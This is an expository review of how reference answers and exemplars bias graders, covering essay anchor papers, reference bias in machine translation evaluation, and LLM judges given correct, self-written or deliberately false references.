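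The two sets of anchors produced ratings that differed in size and in rank order. The difference in rank order is more worrying. A testing agency can add a constant to correct for anchors that make raters stricter by the same amount for everyone, but not for anchors that change which student comes out ahead. The researchers attributed the difference to the anchors because they did not think one group of raters was simply more severe overall.

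This comes close to the exemplar-swapping test in the previous section, but the two sets were not equally good examples of one standard. Anchors from three grade levels may lead raters to value features that a single-grade set doesn't show, such as those found only in older students' writing. The change in rank order could therefore reflect a changed idea of quality as well as credit for resembling an anchor. Either way, a student's rank depended on the choice of anchors, which the rubric had left open.

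Changing the exemplars can also improve scoring. AlphaPlus describes an experiment by Xi and Mollaun (2011) on the speaking section of the Test of English as a Foreign Language. The raters spoke English and at least one Indian language. All of them trained on recorded speech samples, but one group received a set that gave more prominence to native speakers of Indian languages. That group's scoring improved significantly.

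These raters scored speech, so the result may not transfer to essays. But both groups had training and exemplars, and they differed mainly in whose speech the exemplars contained. The result fits the idea that raters judge a kind of performance better once they have heard examples of it at known scores. Compared with the null result from the GCSE experiment, it suggests that exemplars help most when they cover answers that raters would otherwise find hard to score. The GCSE examiners were experienced and seem to have learned little from their exemplars.

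### Agreement about the wrong features

Testing agencies had revived holistic scoring, in which a rater gives each essay a single score for its overall quality, because it produced high agreement among trained raters. Charney (1984) argued that these raters may agree largely because they rely on features that are "easy to pick out" but have nothing to do with writing ability. Her examples, as Meadows and Billington report them, were handwriting, word choice, length and spelling errors. She also described how scoring sessions used peer pressure, monitoring and an insistence on speed to make raters conform.

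Charney described an error that raters could share without having seen an anchor paper, such as a preference for long essays. Anchors would add to the problem if, for example, every high-scoring one were long. A correlation between length and scores does not prove that raters are biased, because good writers may have more to say. To show bias, a researcher has to vary the length or the spelling while holding the rest of the essay constant.

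Huot (1990) listed similar objections, including that training distorts how raters read and stops them from making sound choices. He complained that researchers had responded by developing procedures to make scores more consistent, which did not resolve whether the scores were valid.

Studies of how trained raters read suggest that the distortion has limits. Vaughan (1991) had raters think aloud while scoring essays holistically. Despite similar training, they focused on different elements of the essays and seemed to have individual approaches to reading. Other research that Meadows and Billington review found that training makes each rater more consistent but does not make raters identical to one another. These findings are hard to reconcile with the fear that training makes everyone read in the same shallow way. But they also weaken the case for training, since raters who attend to different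 things have not really adopted a common standard. McNamara (1996) concluded that eliminating the differences between raters is "unachievable and possibly undesirable".

Freedman (1981) nevertheless found that just a few key words from the head examiner at the start of a session could significantly affect how consistently raters scored. An anchor paper with the head examiner's notes is a longer cue of the same kind, and raters keep it beside them all day.

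Rezaei and Lovorn ran the kind of controlled test that Charney's argument calls for, but with a rubric and no exemplars. They wrote two essays answering a question about the history, effects and technology of economic globalization. One was polished but did not properly answer the question. The other answered every part, but the researchers had inserted 20 errors of spelling, grammar and structure. More than 300 college students, many of them teachers, each graded one of the essays out of 100, first without a rubric and then with one. The rubric gave only 10 points for writing mechanics.

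| Graders | Essay | Mean without rubric (spread) | Mean with rubric (spread) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education students | Polished, off the question | 79.6 (10.5) | 68.0 (15.1) |
| Education students | Correct, with errors | 72.8 (10.0) | 58.5 (15.0) |
| Business students | Polished, off the question | 67.8 (10.2) | 58.4 (14.3) |
| Business students | Correct, with errors | 73.1 (12.6) | 59.2 (14.9) |

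The spread is the standard deviation, so a higher number means graders agreed less. It rose in all four groups when they used the rubric. Scores also shifted toward the polished essay and away from the correct one. The polished essay's lead grew from 6.8 points to 9.5 among education students, and the correct essay's lead shrank from 5.3 points to 0.8 among business students.

The scores for separate criteria show how the errors lowered the correct essay's score by more than the rubric allowed. It scored about 2.5 points below the polished essay on mechanics, as expected, but it also scored lower on understanding of the argument and grasp of globalization, where it should have scored much higher. Graders gave the polished essay an average of 8.65 points out of 15 for its sources, although it cited none. This is a halo effect, in which a general impression of a piece of work influences the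 scores for its separate qualities. Telling raters to ignore surface errors may not prevent it. Rezaei and Lovorn cite Scannell and Marshall (1966), who found that such errors lowered essay scores even when graders were told to judge only the content.

The experiment was unusual in that every grader used the rubric second, on an essay they had already scored, and few had any training in applying it. Rezaei and Lovorn also point out that real students who know the subject tend to write well, so the two essays represent extremes. The results are still a reason to doubt that rubrics remove bias. But agreement fell along with accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show that raters gain agreement by becoming less accurate.

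They also don't show what effect anchor papers would have had. Under the same rubric, a high-scoring anchor with good content and several spelling mistakes might have shown the graders that such mistakes should lose an essay few points. If all the high-scoring anchors had been free of errors, the graders might have marked the correct essay down even more.

### Answers that the mark scheme did not foresee

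A mark scheme can list the answers that earn credit or state the principle for awarding it. AlphaPlus reports that some researchers prefer the principle, because examiners cannot anticipate every response. For the barometer question, a list might offer two marks for reading the pressure at the top and bottom of the building and two for the calculation. A marker who followed it literally would have to give the stopwatch answer no marks. A scheme based on a principle could offer two marks for a measurement that depends on the building's height and two for a physical law that converts it into a height. The stopwatch answer would then earn full marks, even if the exam board hadn't thought of it.

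The principle is harder to apply than the list, because the marker has to know enough physics to recognize a valid law. Two markers may also disagree about whether an odd method qualifies, but they would rarely disagree about whether it is on a list. AlphaPlus found that clarity and the absence of unnecessary complications were the most consistent themes in research on reliable mark schemes, but it also warned against pursuing simplicity at the expense of validity. Exam boards that judge a mark scheme only by how well markers agree will tend to prefer the list.

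Giving markers both a principle and exemplars does not guarantee that they will use either. AlphaPlus describes the mark schemes for a national English test for 14-year-olds, which gave markers the objectives each question was testing, examples of relevant content, descriptions of each level of performance, and exemplar responses. Markers worked mainly from the level descriptions, only occasionally checked them against the exemplars, and remained unsure about several key issues. The objectives stated the principle behind each question, but the other material obscured it.

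Examiners can also deal with unexpected answers by talking to one another. In the survey by Greatorex and colleagues, 16 of the 35 History examiners said that meetings clarify which idiosyncratic answers are acceptable, and three said that meetings are a chance to amend the mark scheme. The experiment was poorly suited to detecting these benefits because it used small samples of scripts and looked at overall reliability, which a few strange answers would barely affect. Greatorex and colleagues also thought that the answers in their History scripts might have been unusually close to the level descriptions, which would have left little for a meeting to resolve.

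## Do translation judges mark down good translations that differ from the reference?

Many people who judge machine translation can't read the original, so they compare each translation with a reference, a human translation of the same sentence. Most sentences have several good translations, and these judges may mistake a difference from the reference for an error. Researchers have tested for this by giving judges the same translations with different references.

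### Why judges get a reference

In the translation industry, people assess a translation by comparing it with its source text. Machine translation researchers often use a reference instead, mainly so that people who speak only one language can judge. Ma and colleagues give several other reasons. Online crowd workers are unlikely to consult the source if they can also see a reference. Showing the source alone makes the task harder and slower, and scores may be less consistent when judges vary in how well they know the source language.

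Fomicheva and Specia (2016), in *Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation*, objected that judging a translation against a single reference treats translation as if it had one right answer. A reference can also pick one meaning where the source is ambiguous. Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026), in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, give the example "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected", where "his" could mean either man. If the reference makes it Mohan's proposal, a judge who sees the reference but not the source will think that a translation about Ravi's proposal is wrong.

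A physics examiner can work out whether the stopwatch method is sound even if the reference answer uses air pressure, but a judge who can't read Chinese has only the reference as evidence of what a Chinese sentence means. A good translation can therefore lose marks because the judge dislikes its wording, or because the reference itself has a slightly different meaning.

### BLEU, a plain case of reference matching

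BLEU, long the standard automatic metric for translation, is an example of a grader that only matches answers to the reference. It calculates the share of a translation's words, and of its two-, three- and four-word sequences, that also occur in the reference. It combines these shares into a score from 0 to 1 and penalizes translations that are too short.

Fomicheva and Specia's data include a Chinese sentence that literally says that all this is totally beyond your control. The machine translation was "But all this is beyond the control of you", which is clumsy but accurate. Four teams of professional translators each wrote a reference, and a different group of five judges scored the machine translation against each reference from 1 to 5.

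| Reference | Words of the machine translation found in it | Average human score |
|---|---|---|
| But all this is beyond your control. | 6 of 9 | 3.4 |
| However, you cannot choose yourself. | 1 of 9 | 2.0 |
| However, not everything is up to you to decide. | 2 of 9 | 2.0 |
| But you can't choose that. | 2 of 9 | 2.8 |

The machine translation gets a BLEU score of 0.47 against the first reference, with punctuation removed. It scores 0 against any of the others because it shares no two-word sequence with them. "But all this is not beyond your control" means the opposite of the first reference, yet it would score 0.50 against it. BLEU therefore shows both similarity bias and dissimilarity bias on a single sentence.

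The human scores also depended on the reference, but word overlap doesn't fully explain them. The last two references share equally many words with the machine translation, yet their groups' scores differ by 0.8. Some of the low scores may even have been reasonable, because the judges were asked how much of the *reference's* meaning the translation expressed. "You cannot choose yourself" is about choice, and a judge without the Chinese original could fairly conclude that a sentence about control means something else. But a score of 2.0 is still too low for the translation itself.

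### One set of translations, four references

Fomicheva and Specia picked this sentence as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. Their full experiment used 100 machine translations of Chinese news sentences. Twenty native English speakers, all professional translators or researchers in language-related fields, worked in four groups of five, and each group saw a different reference translation. A control group of five bilingual judges saw the Chinese source and no reference. All 25 judges scored all 100 translations.

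Judges with the same reference agreed slightly more than judges with different ones, as reference bias would predict. Average kappa was 0.197 for pairs with the same reference, 0.163 for pairs with different references, and 0.190 for the bilingual judges. On two other versions of kappa, which penalize near misses less, agreement was higher for same-reference pairs than for different-reference pairs by 0.043 and 0.065. Fomicheva and Specia concluded that the reference strongly biased the judges, and they recommended judging translations against the source.

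"Strongly" is hard to justify with a gap of 0.034. The researchers also picked the 100 sentences out of 919 where the machine translation's similarity to the four references varied most. That was a sensible way to look for an effect, but the effect is probably smaller in an ordinary test set.

The study didn't test whether a given translation scored higher when judged against the reference it most resembled, as similarity and dissimilarity bias predict. If anything, the group averages suggest the opposite. The fourth group's references were the least similar to the machine translations (BLEU score 0.106), but its judges gave the highest average score, 2.74. The first group's references were much more similar (0.165), but its judges gave the lowest average, 1.98.

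### The statistical dispute

Ma and colleagues re-analyzed the data and found several mistakes in the confidence intervals, the ranges that show how far each average might be off by chance. The usual method, the bootstrap, draws many random samples from the data, each as large as the original and with repeats allowed, and measures how much the result varies. Fomicheva and Specia's code drew only 50 samples, made them smaller than the original data and did not allow repeats. The intervals it labelled 99% also covered a much smaller share of the results. After Ma and colleagues corrected these mistakes, the intervals for same-reference and different-reference pairs overlapped, even at the less demanding 95% level.

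The correction removes the proof of a difference, but it doesn't show that there was none, because two 95% intervals can overlap a little even when the difference between the averages is significant. On the other hand, the corrected intervals may still be too narrow, because the bootstrap treats pairs of judges as independent. The 20 judges form 40 same-reference pairs and 150 different-reference pairs, so each judge appears in many pairs. Twenty judges and 100 sentences were probably too few to settle whether a gap this small was real.

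Ma and colleagues also compared the kappas of individual pairs of judges. Kappa differed significantly in 13% of the comparisons between a pair who used the same reference and a pair who used different ones, and in 12% of the comparisons within each type. This adds little, because a kappa from one pair of judges and 100 sentences is too imprecise to detect a difference of 0.034.

Their last objection concerned the average scores. Fomicheva and Specia had attributed the differences between the four groups' averages, which spanned 0.76 points, to the references. But individual judges who shared a reference differed by as much as 0.97 points, so the groups might have differed because some contained harsher or more lenient judges. Judges vary a lot in this way. Knowles and Lo (2024), in *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*, found large differences in how people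 used a 100-point scale to score the same translations.

However, 0.76 is a range of group averages and 0.97 is a range of individual judges, and averages of five people should vary much less than individuals. Across the four groups, the range among judges with the same reference averaged about 0.77. If differences in leniency were the only cause, the four group averages should range over roughly 0.3. The actual range of 0.76 is more than twice that, so the references probably shifted the scores, provided the groups were otherwise alike.

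As with anchor papers, such a shift matters most if it changes the order of the translations, which group averages can't show.

### Scoring against a corrected version

Ma and colleagues then ran the test described earlier. In separate runs, crowd workers scored each machine translation from 0 to 100 against an ordinary reference and against its own corrected version. Each final score was the average of at least 15 ratings. The translators who made the corrections saw the source but no other reference, and did not know the study's purpose.

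The two sets of scores correlated at 0.885 for the 100 Chinese–English translations and at 0.854 for 70 English–Spanish ones. BLEU scores, computed with the ordinary reference, correlated with the corrected-version scores at only 0.399 for Chinese–English and 0.588 for English–Spanish. The human judges were clearly not scoring the way BLEU does, and Ma and colleagues reported no significant evidence of reference bias.

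Only one translation in each set scored high against its corrected version but low against the ordinary reference. In the Chinese–English case, the reference contained a mistake. In the English–Spanish case, the machine translated "A straightforward man" as *un hombre sencillo* (a simple or unpretentious man), while the reference had *un hombre sincero* (a sincere man). Ma and colleagues considered both translations correct.

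They did not count either case as good evidence of bias, but both were good translations that lost marks for differing from the reference, which fits their own definition of dissimilarity bias. Two cases in 170 is a low rate, although with so few translations the true rate could be as high as about 4%.

With 15 judges per translation, the variance model roughly predicts a correlation between the two sets of scores of 0.67 for the harmful exemplar and 0.89 for the benign one. The observed correlation of 0.885 is therefore evidence against a large effect but consistent with the modest one the model predicts for the benign exemplar. It is also compatible with no effect at all, if each crowd worker's noise had about twice the variance of true quality. Repeating the run with the ordinary reference would have shown how much of the shortfall from a correlation of 1 was noise.

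Averaging the crowd's scores reduces noise, which makes a shared bias easier to see. But a single judge could be more biased than the average. In their experiment, Fomicheva and Specia counted each judge's scores separately, so disagreement about everything else could easily have hidden a small effect.

Both experiments used poor translations. Fomicheva and Specia's group averages lie between 2 (the translation expressed "little" of the reference's meaning) and 3 ("much"). Dissimilarity bias affects good translations, and a set like this contains few. Large differences in quality also inflate the correlation. If the variance of quality in the benign case fell to a quarter of its value, with everything else unchanged, the correlation would drop from 0.89 to 0.68. As translation systems improve and their outputs differ less in quality, the same preference for familiar wording can influence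 the ranking more.

### A larger test with better translations

*Machine Translation Human Evaluation* (Bentivogli, Cettolo and colleagues, 2018) used more data and newer systems. Nine neural systems translated 603 TED talk sentences from Dutch into German and from Romanian into Italian. Bilingual linguists scored every translation twice, once against the source and once against a reference, and professional translators corrected all the translations.

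The researchers counted the word edits needed to turn one text into another, per 100 words. The Dutch–German outputs were 66 edits from the independent reference but only 30 from their own corrected versions. For Romanian–Italian, the figures were 62 and 31. About half of the apparent errors were therefore just different ways of saying the same thing, and a metric that counts word matches would penalize them all.

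They then compared the human scores with two of these distances. One was the distance to the closest of nine corrected versions, a fair measure of how much was wrong with the translation. The other was the distance to the reference that the reference-based judges had seen. The correlations are negative because better translations need fewer edits.

| Language pair | What judges saw | Correlation with corrections needed | Correlation with distance from the reference |
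|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch–German | Source | −0.55 | −0.19 |
| Dutch–German | Reference | −0.45 | −0.36 |
| Romanian–Italian | Source | −0.53 | −0.21 |
| Romanian–Italian | Reference | −0.45 | −0.36 |

When judges saw the reference, their scores depended less on a translation's errors and more on its distance from the reference. Extra noise can't explain this, because it would have weakened both correlations, and the correlation with distance became stronger. This is better evidence of reference bias than either earlier experiment, and Bentivogli and colleagues concluded that the bias affects human judges as well as automatic metrics.

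The effect is still moderate. Even when judges had a reference, their scores tracked real errors more closely than similarity to the reference's wording. The experiment also doesn't separate judges who penalize unfamiliar wording from judges who correctly notice that the reference and the translation differ in meaning. A low score for *Un hombre sencillo* would count against the judge in either case.

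### A disputed claim of human parity

A moderate bias can change the result when scores are close. In 2019 the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs the field's main annual competition, found that the best German–English systems had reached human parity, meaning their scores did not differ significantly from a human translator's. Judges had compared the machine and human translations with a second human translation, the reference.

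*Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (Toral, 2020) compared a machine translation and a human translation with a second human translation, which served as the reference. The machine translation was much closer to the reference, with a BLEU score of 35.9 out of 100, against 21.9 for the first human translation. But when two professional translators ranked the translations of 317 sentences against the source, both preferred the first human translation to the machine's more often than the reverse, one by 46% to 34% of cases and the other by 57% to 35%. Both also preferred it to the reference.

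Toral concluded that reference bias seemed to have played a role in the parity claim. But he had changed the judges as well as the reference, since crowd workers and machine translation researchers had done the original scoring. One judge in his study, who read German well but was not a translator, also worked from the source and preferred the machine translation by 66% to 19%. A lack of translation expertise could therefore have produced the parity result even without reference bias.

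### What human evaluation does now

WMT has since stopped using references in its main human evaluation. Almost all of its language pairs used them in 2018, as Knowles and Lo recount, and some pairs switched to the source from 2019. *Findings of the 2023 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT23)* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2023) reports that the organizers dropped reference-based crowd scoring and had professionals judge every pair against the source. The change in judges probably mattered too. Toral reports that in 2019 fewer than half of the crowd workers' ratings came from people who had passed quality control.

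References had also become less trustworthy. Kocmi and colleagues found that the Chinese–English reference in 2023 was worse than most of the machine translations. A judge relying on it could have marked a system down for translating a sentence better than the reference did.

*Beyond Prompts* (2026) describes MQM and ESA as the de facto standard methods at WMT. In both, judges read the source and mark each error in the translation. MQM calculates a score from the type and severity of the errors, while ESA judges give their own score from 0 to 100. Because judges must mark specific errors, they should find it harder to penalize a translation just for differing from the reference, though they can still mark a sound but unusual phrase as an error.

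The latest version shows judges several translations at once. In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), professional translators scored ten English–Japanese translations, nine by machines and one by a person. When judges saw three translations side by side, the average difference between two judges' scores fell from 20 points to 17, and the time per passage from 78 seconds to 54.

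The other translations on the screen are exemplars of a sort, so they could bias the scores. To check, Zouhar and colleagues compared the scores a system's output received beside similar translations with those it received beside dissimilar ones. Similar translations lowered its score by only about 0.2 points out of 100 on average, whereas a judge who rewarded resemblance would have raised it. Stronger translations lowered it by about 0.5 points. The judges could see the source text and had not been told that any of the translations was correct, which may be why the other translations had so little influence. The study measured agreement and the stability of the rankings, but it had no independent measure of accuracy.

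More agreement among translation judges is not always a good sign either. Knowles and Lo describe a 2021 study by Castilho in which judges agreed most when they scored single sentences in random order, and less when they saw the sentences in context. Castilho suggested that people may be more forgiving of ambiguities and errors when they lack the context to recognize them.

Some judges may not need a reference even when they can't see the source. Picinini and Castilho (2025), in *Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, had four professional translators rate translations and mark errors with and without the source text, and found comparable results. But the sample was small, and a fluent mistranslation can be impossible to spot from the translation alone.

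References are still used for automatic metrics. For its 2026 metrics competition, WMT (2026) planned to provide references for only some language pairs, and to make them from machine translations that people had corrected or that a program had selected and reviewed. Bentivogli and colleagues' results offer some support for using corrected machine translations, since a corrected version of another system's output was a better reference than an independent human translation. But references made from machine translations may favor translations worded like machine output.

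A metric that receives both the source and the reference may still rely mostly on the reference. Gain and colleagues tested COMET, a metric trained on human ratings that receives the source, the reference and the translation. They took 6,902 good translations and replaced either the source or the reference with one from an unrelated sentence. Replacing the source lowered the average score from 0.88 to 0.84, while replacing the reference lowered it to 0.45. Two newer metrics were more balanced, but the reference still had the larger effect overall. Because the substitute references were unrelated to the translations, the test shows how heavily the metrics depend on a reference, but not how they score a valid translation with different wording. Gain and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Huang and colleagues in which references consistently improved LLM graders of translation, while the source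 sometimes didn't help or made them worse.

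## How much does a reference help when there is one right answer, and what if it is wrong?

A reference should help most with a factual question or a calculation, where an answer that resembles it is usually right. But the grader may be unable to answer the question correctly on its own, and the reference may be wrong. These simpler problems matter more on such tasks than dissimilarity bias.

### Graders without a reference accept too much

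Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, had eleven models judge whether answers from three weaker models were right. On MMLU Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, the share of answers each grader accepted was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that were right. On GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems that the stronger graders could almost always solve, the excess was only 1 to 7 points.

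Ignorance explains only some of this generosity. Lin and colleagues found that strong graders such as Llama 3.1 405B had an F1 score of only about 60% even on MMLU Pro questions that the grader had answered correctly and the other model had not. (F1 combines the share of accepted answers that are right with the share of right answers accepted.) *From Calculation to Adjudication* found that math graders tend to favor stronger models' answers even when those answers are wrong, perhaps because a strong model's mistakes are better written.

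*LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Kranti and Vajjala, 2026) tested graders in three languages and also found that they gave too much credit to wrong answers. Adding a reference reversed as many as 85% of the verdicts, but that figure comes from the most extreme settings and isn't a good estimate for a typical grader. In a sample compared with human annotations, the changes generally brought the verdicts closer to the human ones. Kranti and Vajjala recommend testing a grader on a sample with references before trusting it without them.

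Graders that give ratings instead of verdicts have the same tendency. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 of them on responses to 5,000 general prompts. Their ratings bunched near the top of the scale, because most responses seem strong in isolation.

One exception is *Beyond Case Law* (2026), in which an AI grader of legal answers agreed with human raters, who had the official answers, in 88.3% of cases. When it erred, it was usually too strict, rejecting 15% of the answers the raters considered right but accepting only 3% of those they considered wrong. Some of the rejected answers were consistent with the facts but less specific than the grader required.

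### The same responses with and without a reference

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) reports the most informative test of what a correct reference adds. Financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with worked answers, spending about an hour on each. In one question, a company leases telephones for two years, paying $3,000 at the start, $9,000 after one year and $9,000 after two. The question asks how the lease affects the company's accounts for the first nine months. The payments average $10,500 a year, so the correct expense for nine months is $7,875, even though the company has paid only $3,000 by then.

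The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, which gave 1,200 responses, and three people marked each response as correct, incorrect or unsure. A response with any mistake counted as incorrect. After dropping the 14% of cases without a clear verdict, the researchers had five of the models grade the rest. Each model graded once with no reference, once with its own answer as the reference, and once with a human-written reference.

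The table shows each grader's agreement with the human markers, measured by Cohen's kappa and split by whether the grader had answered the question correctly itself.

| Grader | Answered correctly: no reference | Own answer | Human reference | Answered incorrectly: no reference | Own answer | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
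| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

On questions that GPT-4o had got wrong, its agreement with people rose from 0.16 without a reference to 0.81 with a human-written one. The paper's first version reported 0.21 without a reference, 0.24 with GPT-4o's own answer and 0.67 with a human reference. These figures rest on at most 61 questions, and their margin of error of about 0.14 is too wide to tell whether GPT-4o's own answer made any difference. The gain from the human reference is far larger than that margin and appears with all five graders.

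Given a human reference, GPT-4o had a higher kappa on the questions it couldn't answer than on those it could. This odd result is probably an artifact of kappa, which tends to be low when nearly all the responses in a group are right. By F1 score, GPT-4o did about equally well on the two groups, at 0.84 and 0.86.

Krumdick and colleagues concluded that graders without a correct reference are reliable only on questions they can answer. Lin and colleagues give a reason to doubt part of this. Questions that the grader gets right tend to be easy, so other models usually get them right too, and a grader that accepts almost everything will seem to do well on them. After controlling for whether the candidate answer was right, Lin and colleagues found only a weak link between answering a question correctly and grading it correctly. This objection affects comparisons between the two halves of the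 table, but not the gain from a reference, because the grader marks the same responses with and without one.

A good reference could also make up for a weaker grader. Across all the questions, the small Qwen 2.5 7B reached a kappa of 0.63 with human references, while GPT-4o reached 0.47 with no reference and 0.52 with its own answers as references. Kumar and colleagues found a comparable gain on HaluEval, a set of right and fabricated answers, where a reference raised balanced accuracy from 0.645 to 0.919. Part of that gain was mechanical, because the right answers repeated the reference.

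### The human markers had the reference too

Krumdick and colleagues' human graders could see the same human-written references as the AI graders. They were told to grade "as if the reference is correct" and to report any error in a separate note. Some of the agreement between them and the AI graders could therefore come from sharing a reference, which is the contamination described earlier.

The risk is small for final answers, since other professionals had checked the references and the questions were meant to have only one answer. It is larger for methods, because markers were told to fail a response with the right answer if its intermediate steps disagreed with the reference. In the lease example, the reference divides the payments over two years and takes nine-twelfths of one year, but a response could instead divide them over 24 months and multiply by nine. Both methods give $7,875,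 and a sensible marker would pass both, but under this rule a marker could count the different method as a disagreement and fail the response.

Another comparison in the paper helps to estimate the effect. The researchers took the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly and gave all five graders various references for them. These included GPT-4o's own answers, which people had verified as correct but which were not the texts the human markers had used.

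| Reference shown to the graders | Kappa with human markers |
|---|---|
| Human-written, same as the markers' | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o and verified | 0.61 |
| From an unrelated question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Human-written, then edited to be wrong | 0.21 |

This is close to the test that gives some graders the same exemplar and others a different one of equal quality. Compared with no reference, the human reference raised agreement by 0.23 and the different correct reference by 0.15, so about two-thirds of the gain did not depend on using the markers' text. The remaining third may come from conformity to that text, better explanations in the human references, or chance, since the margins of error are 0.06 to 0.08.

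When the reference belonged to another question, agreement stayed about where it was without a reference. The prompt described the reference as always correct, so a grader that only compared responses with the reference would have failed almost all of them. The result suggests that the graders mostly ignored the irrelevant text.

### Favoring one's own answers

AI graders may be lenient toward their own answers, a tendency researchers call self-preference. Krumdick and colleagues found that, on average, graders accepted wrong answers more often when they had written them. The gap was especially large when graders had no reference or used their own answer as one. A human reference reduced the gap and the overall error rate. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024), an earlier study by Badshah and Sajjad, found no significant self-preference when graders had references, and reported that models could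 grade questions they had failed to answer.

Favoritism may explain only part of this gap. A model is a poor grader of any answer to a question it got wrong, and all of its own wrong answers are to such questions. Some of the other models' wrong answers are to questions it can answer, so it has a better chance of catching them. Isolating favoritism would require comparing a grader's verdicts on its own wrong answers with its verdicts on other models' wrong answers to the same questions. Whatever the cause of the gap, a correct reference should help, because it provides information the grader lacked when it wrote its answer.

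### References with mistakes in them

References are often less reliable than their name implies. GPT-4 wrote the references for the 40 MT-Bench questions, and the benchmark's standard grading procedure shows them to the grader. When Krumdick and colleagues checked them, 15 were either incorrect or inconsistent (the final answer was right but the reasoning was not). They had to rewrite these before running their own experiment.

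To measure the damage from a wrong reference, researchers changed the final answers in correct references but kept the style the same. The graders' agreement with human markers fell to 0.21, less than half their agreement with no reference. They rarely accepted wrong responses but rejected many right ones, as one would expect if they were comparing each response with the false answer.

In the table, a correct reference adds 0.23 to kappa and a wrong one subtracts 0.25. If these effects averaged out, references would do more harm than good once about half of them were wrong. At MT-Bench's error rate of 15 in 40, references would still help, but most of their benefit would be lost. This is only an approximation, because kappas do not average neatly and some of the 15 had correct final answers.

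A wrong reference did the most harm on questions the graders could answer themselves, where it cut their agreement with people from a kappa of 0.56 to 0.22. On questions they could not answer, it made little difference, with a kappa of 0.24 compared with 0.22 for no reference.

GPT-4o sometimes overruled a wrong reference. One edited reference swapped the definitions of annuities, which pay a steady income, and individual retirement accounts, which hold savings. GPT-4o pointed out the error and passed a response that had the definitions right, despite being told that the reference was always correct. But when graders accepted a response that contradicted a wrong reference, it was more often because they made a reasoning mistake, such as claiming that the two agreed, than because they identified the error.

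### When the grader writes its own reference

A developer without an answer key can have the grader answer the question first and use that answer as the reference. This takes little work, but any mistake in the grader's answer becomes part of the standard. Suppose a grader answers the lease question with $3,000, the amount the company has paid. The correct response, $7,875, would then fail, while a response from another model that also confuses payments with expenses would pass. Repeating the grading with the same reference would not expose the error.

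Lin and colleagues tested this method without telling the grader where the reference came from. The prompt asked the grader to solve the problem again and compare its new solution with the reference and the candidate answer, so it had a chance to notice a mistake. But its grading still became much more dependent on its first answer. After controlling for whether the candidate answer was right, the correlation between answering a question correctly and grading it correctly rose by about 0.35 on average. For Llama 3.1 405B on MMLU Pro, it rose from 0.28 to 0.57.

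Lin and colleagues present this as an advantage, because developers could then choose a grader by its scores on ordinary tests. That works if the grader is good at the subject. On MMLU Pro, self-written references improved grading only for models that answered more than about half of the questions correctly. The researchers expect the threshold to differ on other datasets. They also warn that a grader whose own answer is wrong may penalize a right answer for not matching it.

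Krumdick and colleagues found that a reference can help or hurt the same grader, depending on whether the reference is correct. They asked GPT-4o to pick the correct response from a pair, with and without its own answer as a reference. The reference raised its kappa from 0.78 to 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly, but lowered it from 0.30 to 0.16 on questions it had answered incorrectly. The average can therefore improve while grading gets worse on the hardest questions, which best separate strong models.

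People may not need to write every reference from scratch. GPT-4o's verified answers worked almost as well as human-written ones when used as references, and Krumdick and colleagues concluded that correctness matters more than who wrote the reference. But someone still has to check the answers, and a model's verified references may still increase its preference for its own answers.

### What graders do with a false reference

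The swapped-reference experiment in *Judging Against the Reference* tested whether graders would follow a reference they had reason to disbelieve.

1. The researchers took about 3,450 questions from four datasets: NQ-Open and PopQA (general knowledge), SciQ (science) and FreshQA (facts that may change over time).
2. They replaced each reference with a false one. In a "random swap", this was another answer of the same type from the same dataset, such as a different person or number. In a "plausible swap", GPT-5 wrote a believable wrong answer.
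3. GPT-4o wrote two candidate answers to each question, one that agreed with the true reference and one that agreed with the false one.
4. Thirteen models graded both candidates against both references. They were supposed to go by the reference, so the right verdict was to accept a candidate that agreed with it and reject one that did not, whatever the facts.

For example, one question asks how many University of California campuses there are. The true reference is 10, and the randomly swapped one is 126. With the false reference, the grader should accept "126" and reject "10".

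GPT-4o gave the right verdict on 98.5% of SciQ answers with the true references, but on only 49.8% with randomly swapped ones. Plausible swaps lowered its accuracy less, from 99.1% to 77.1%. Random swaps lowered GPT-5's accuracy only slightly, from 97.6% to 95.3%.

The separate results for each type of answer show that the 49.8% accuracy does not come from guessing. The table gives these results for random swaps on SciQ, rounded to the nearest percent.

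| Grader | Accepts answers that match the false reference | Accepts true answers | Accuracy by the study's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 15% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 32% | 19% | 57% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 47% | 77% | 35% |
| Qwen 3 30B | 15% | 16% | 49% |
| Qwen 3 4B, reasoning | 93% | 76% | 58% |
| Qwen 3 30B, reasoning | 94% | 25% | 85% |
| GPT-5 | 99% | 8% | 95% |

GPT-4o rejected nearly everything. It behaved as if an answer had to match both the reference and its own knowledge, which no answer could do when the two conflicted. The small reasoning version of Qwen 3 accepted most answers that matched either the reference or its own knowledge. Qwen 2.5 72B accepted more true answers than answers that matched the reference. None of these three graders simply conformed to the reference, but a single accuracy figure would not show how differently they departed from it.

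Several further tests suggest that the models' own knowledge causes the drop in accuracy. When the false reference was an answer the grader itself believed, accuracy barely fell. The drop was also smaller for facts that change quickly, which a model has less reason to be confident about. False references that named famous people caused larger drops than ones that named obscure people, presumably because a model knows enough about someone like Dwayne Johnson to be sure that he did not play the Elephant Man.

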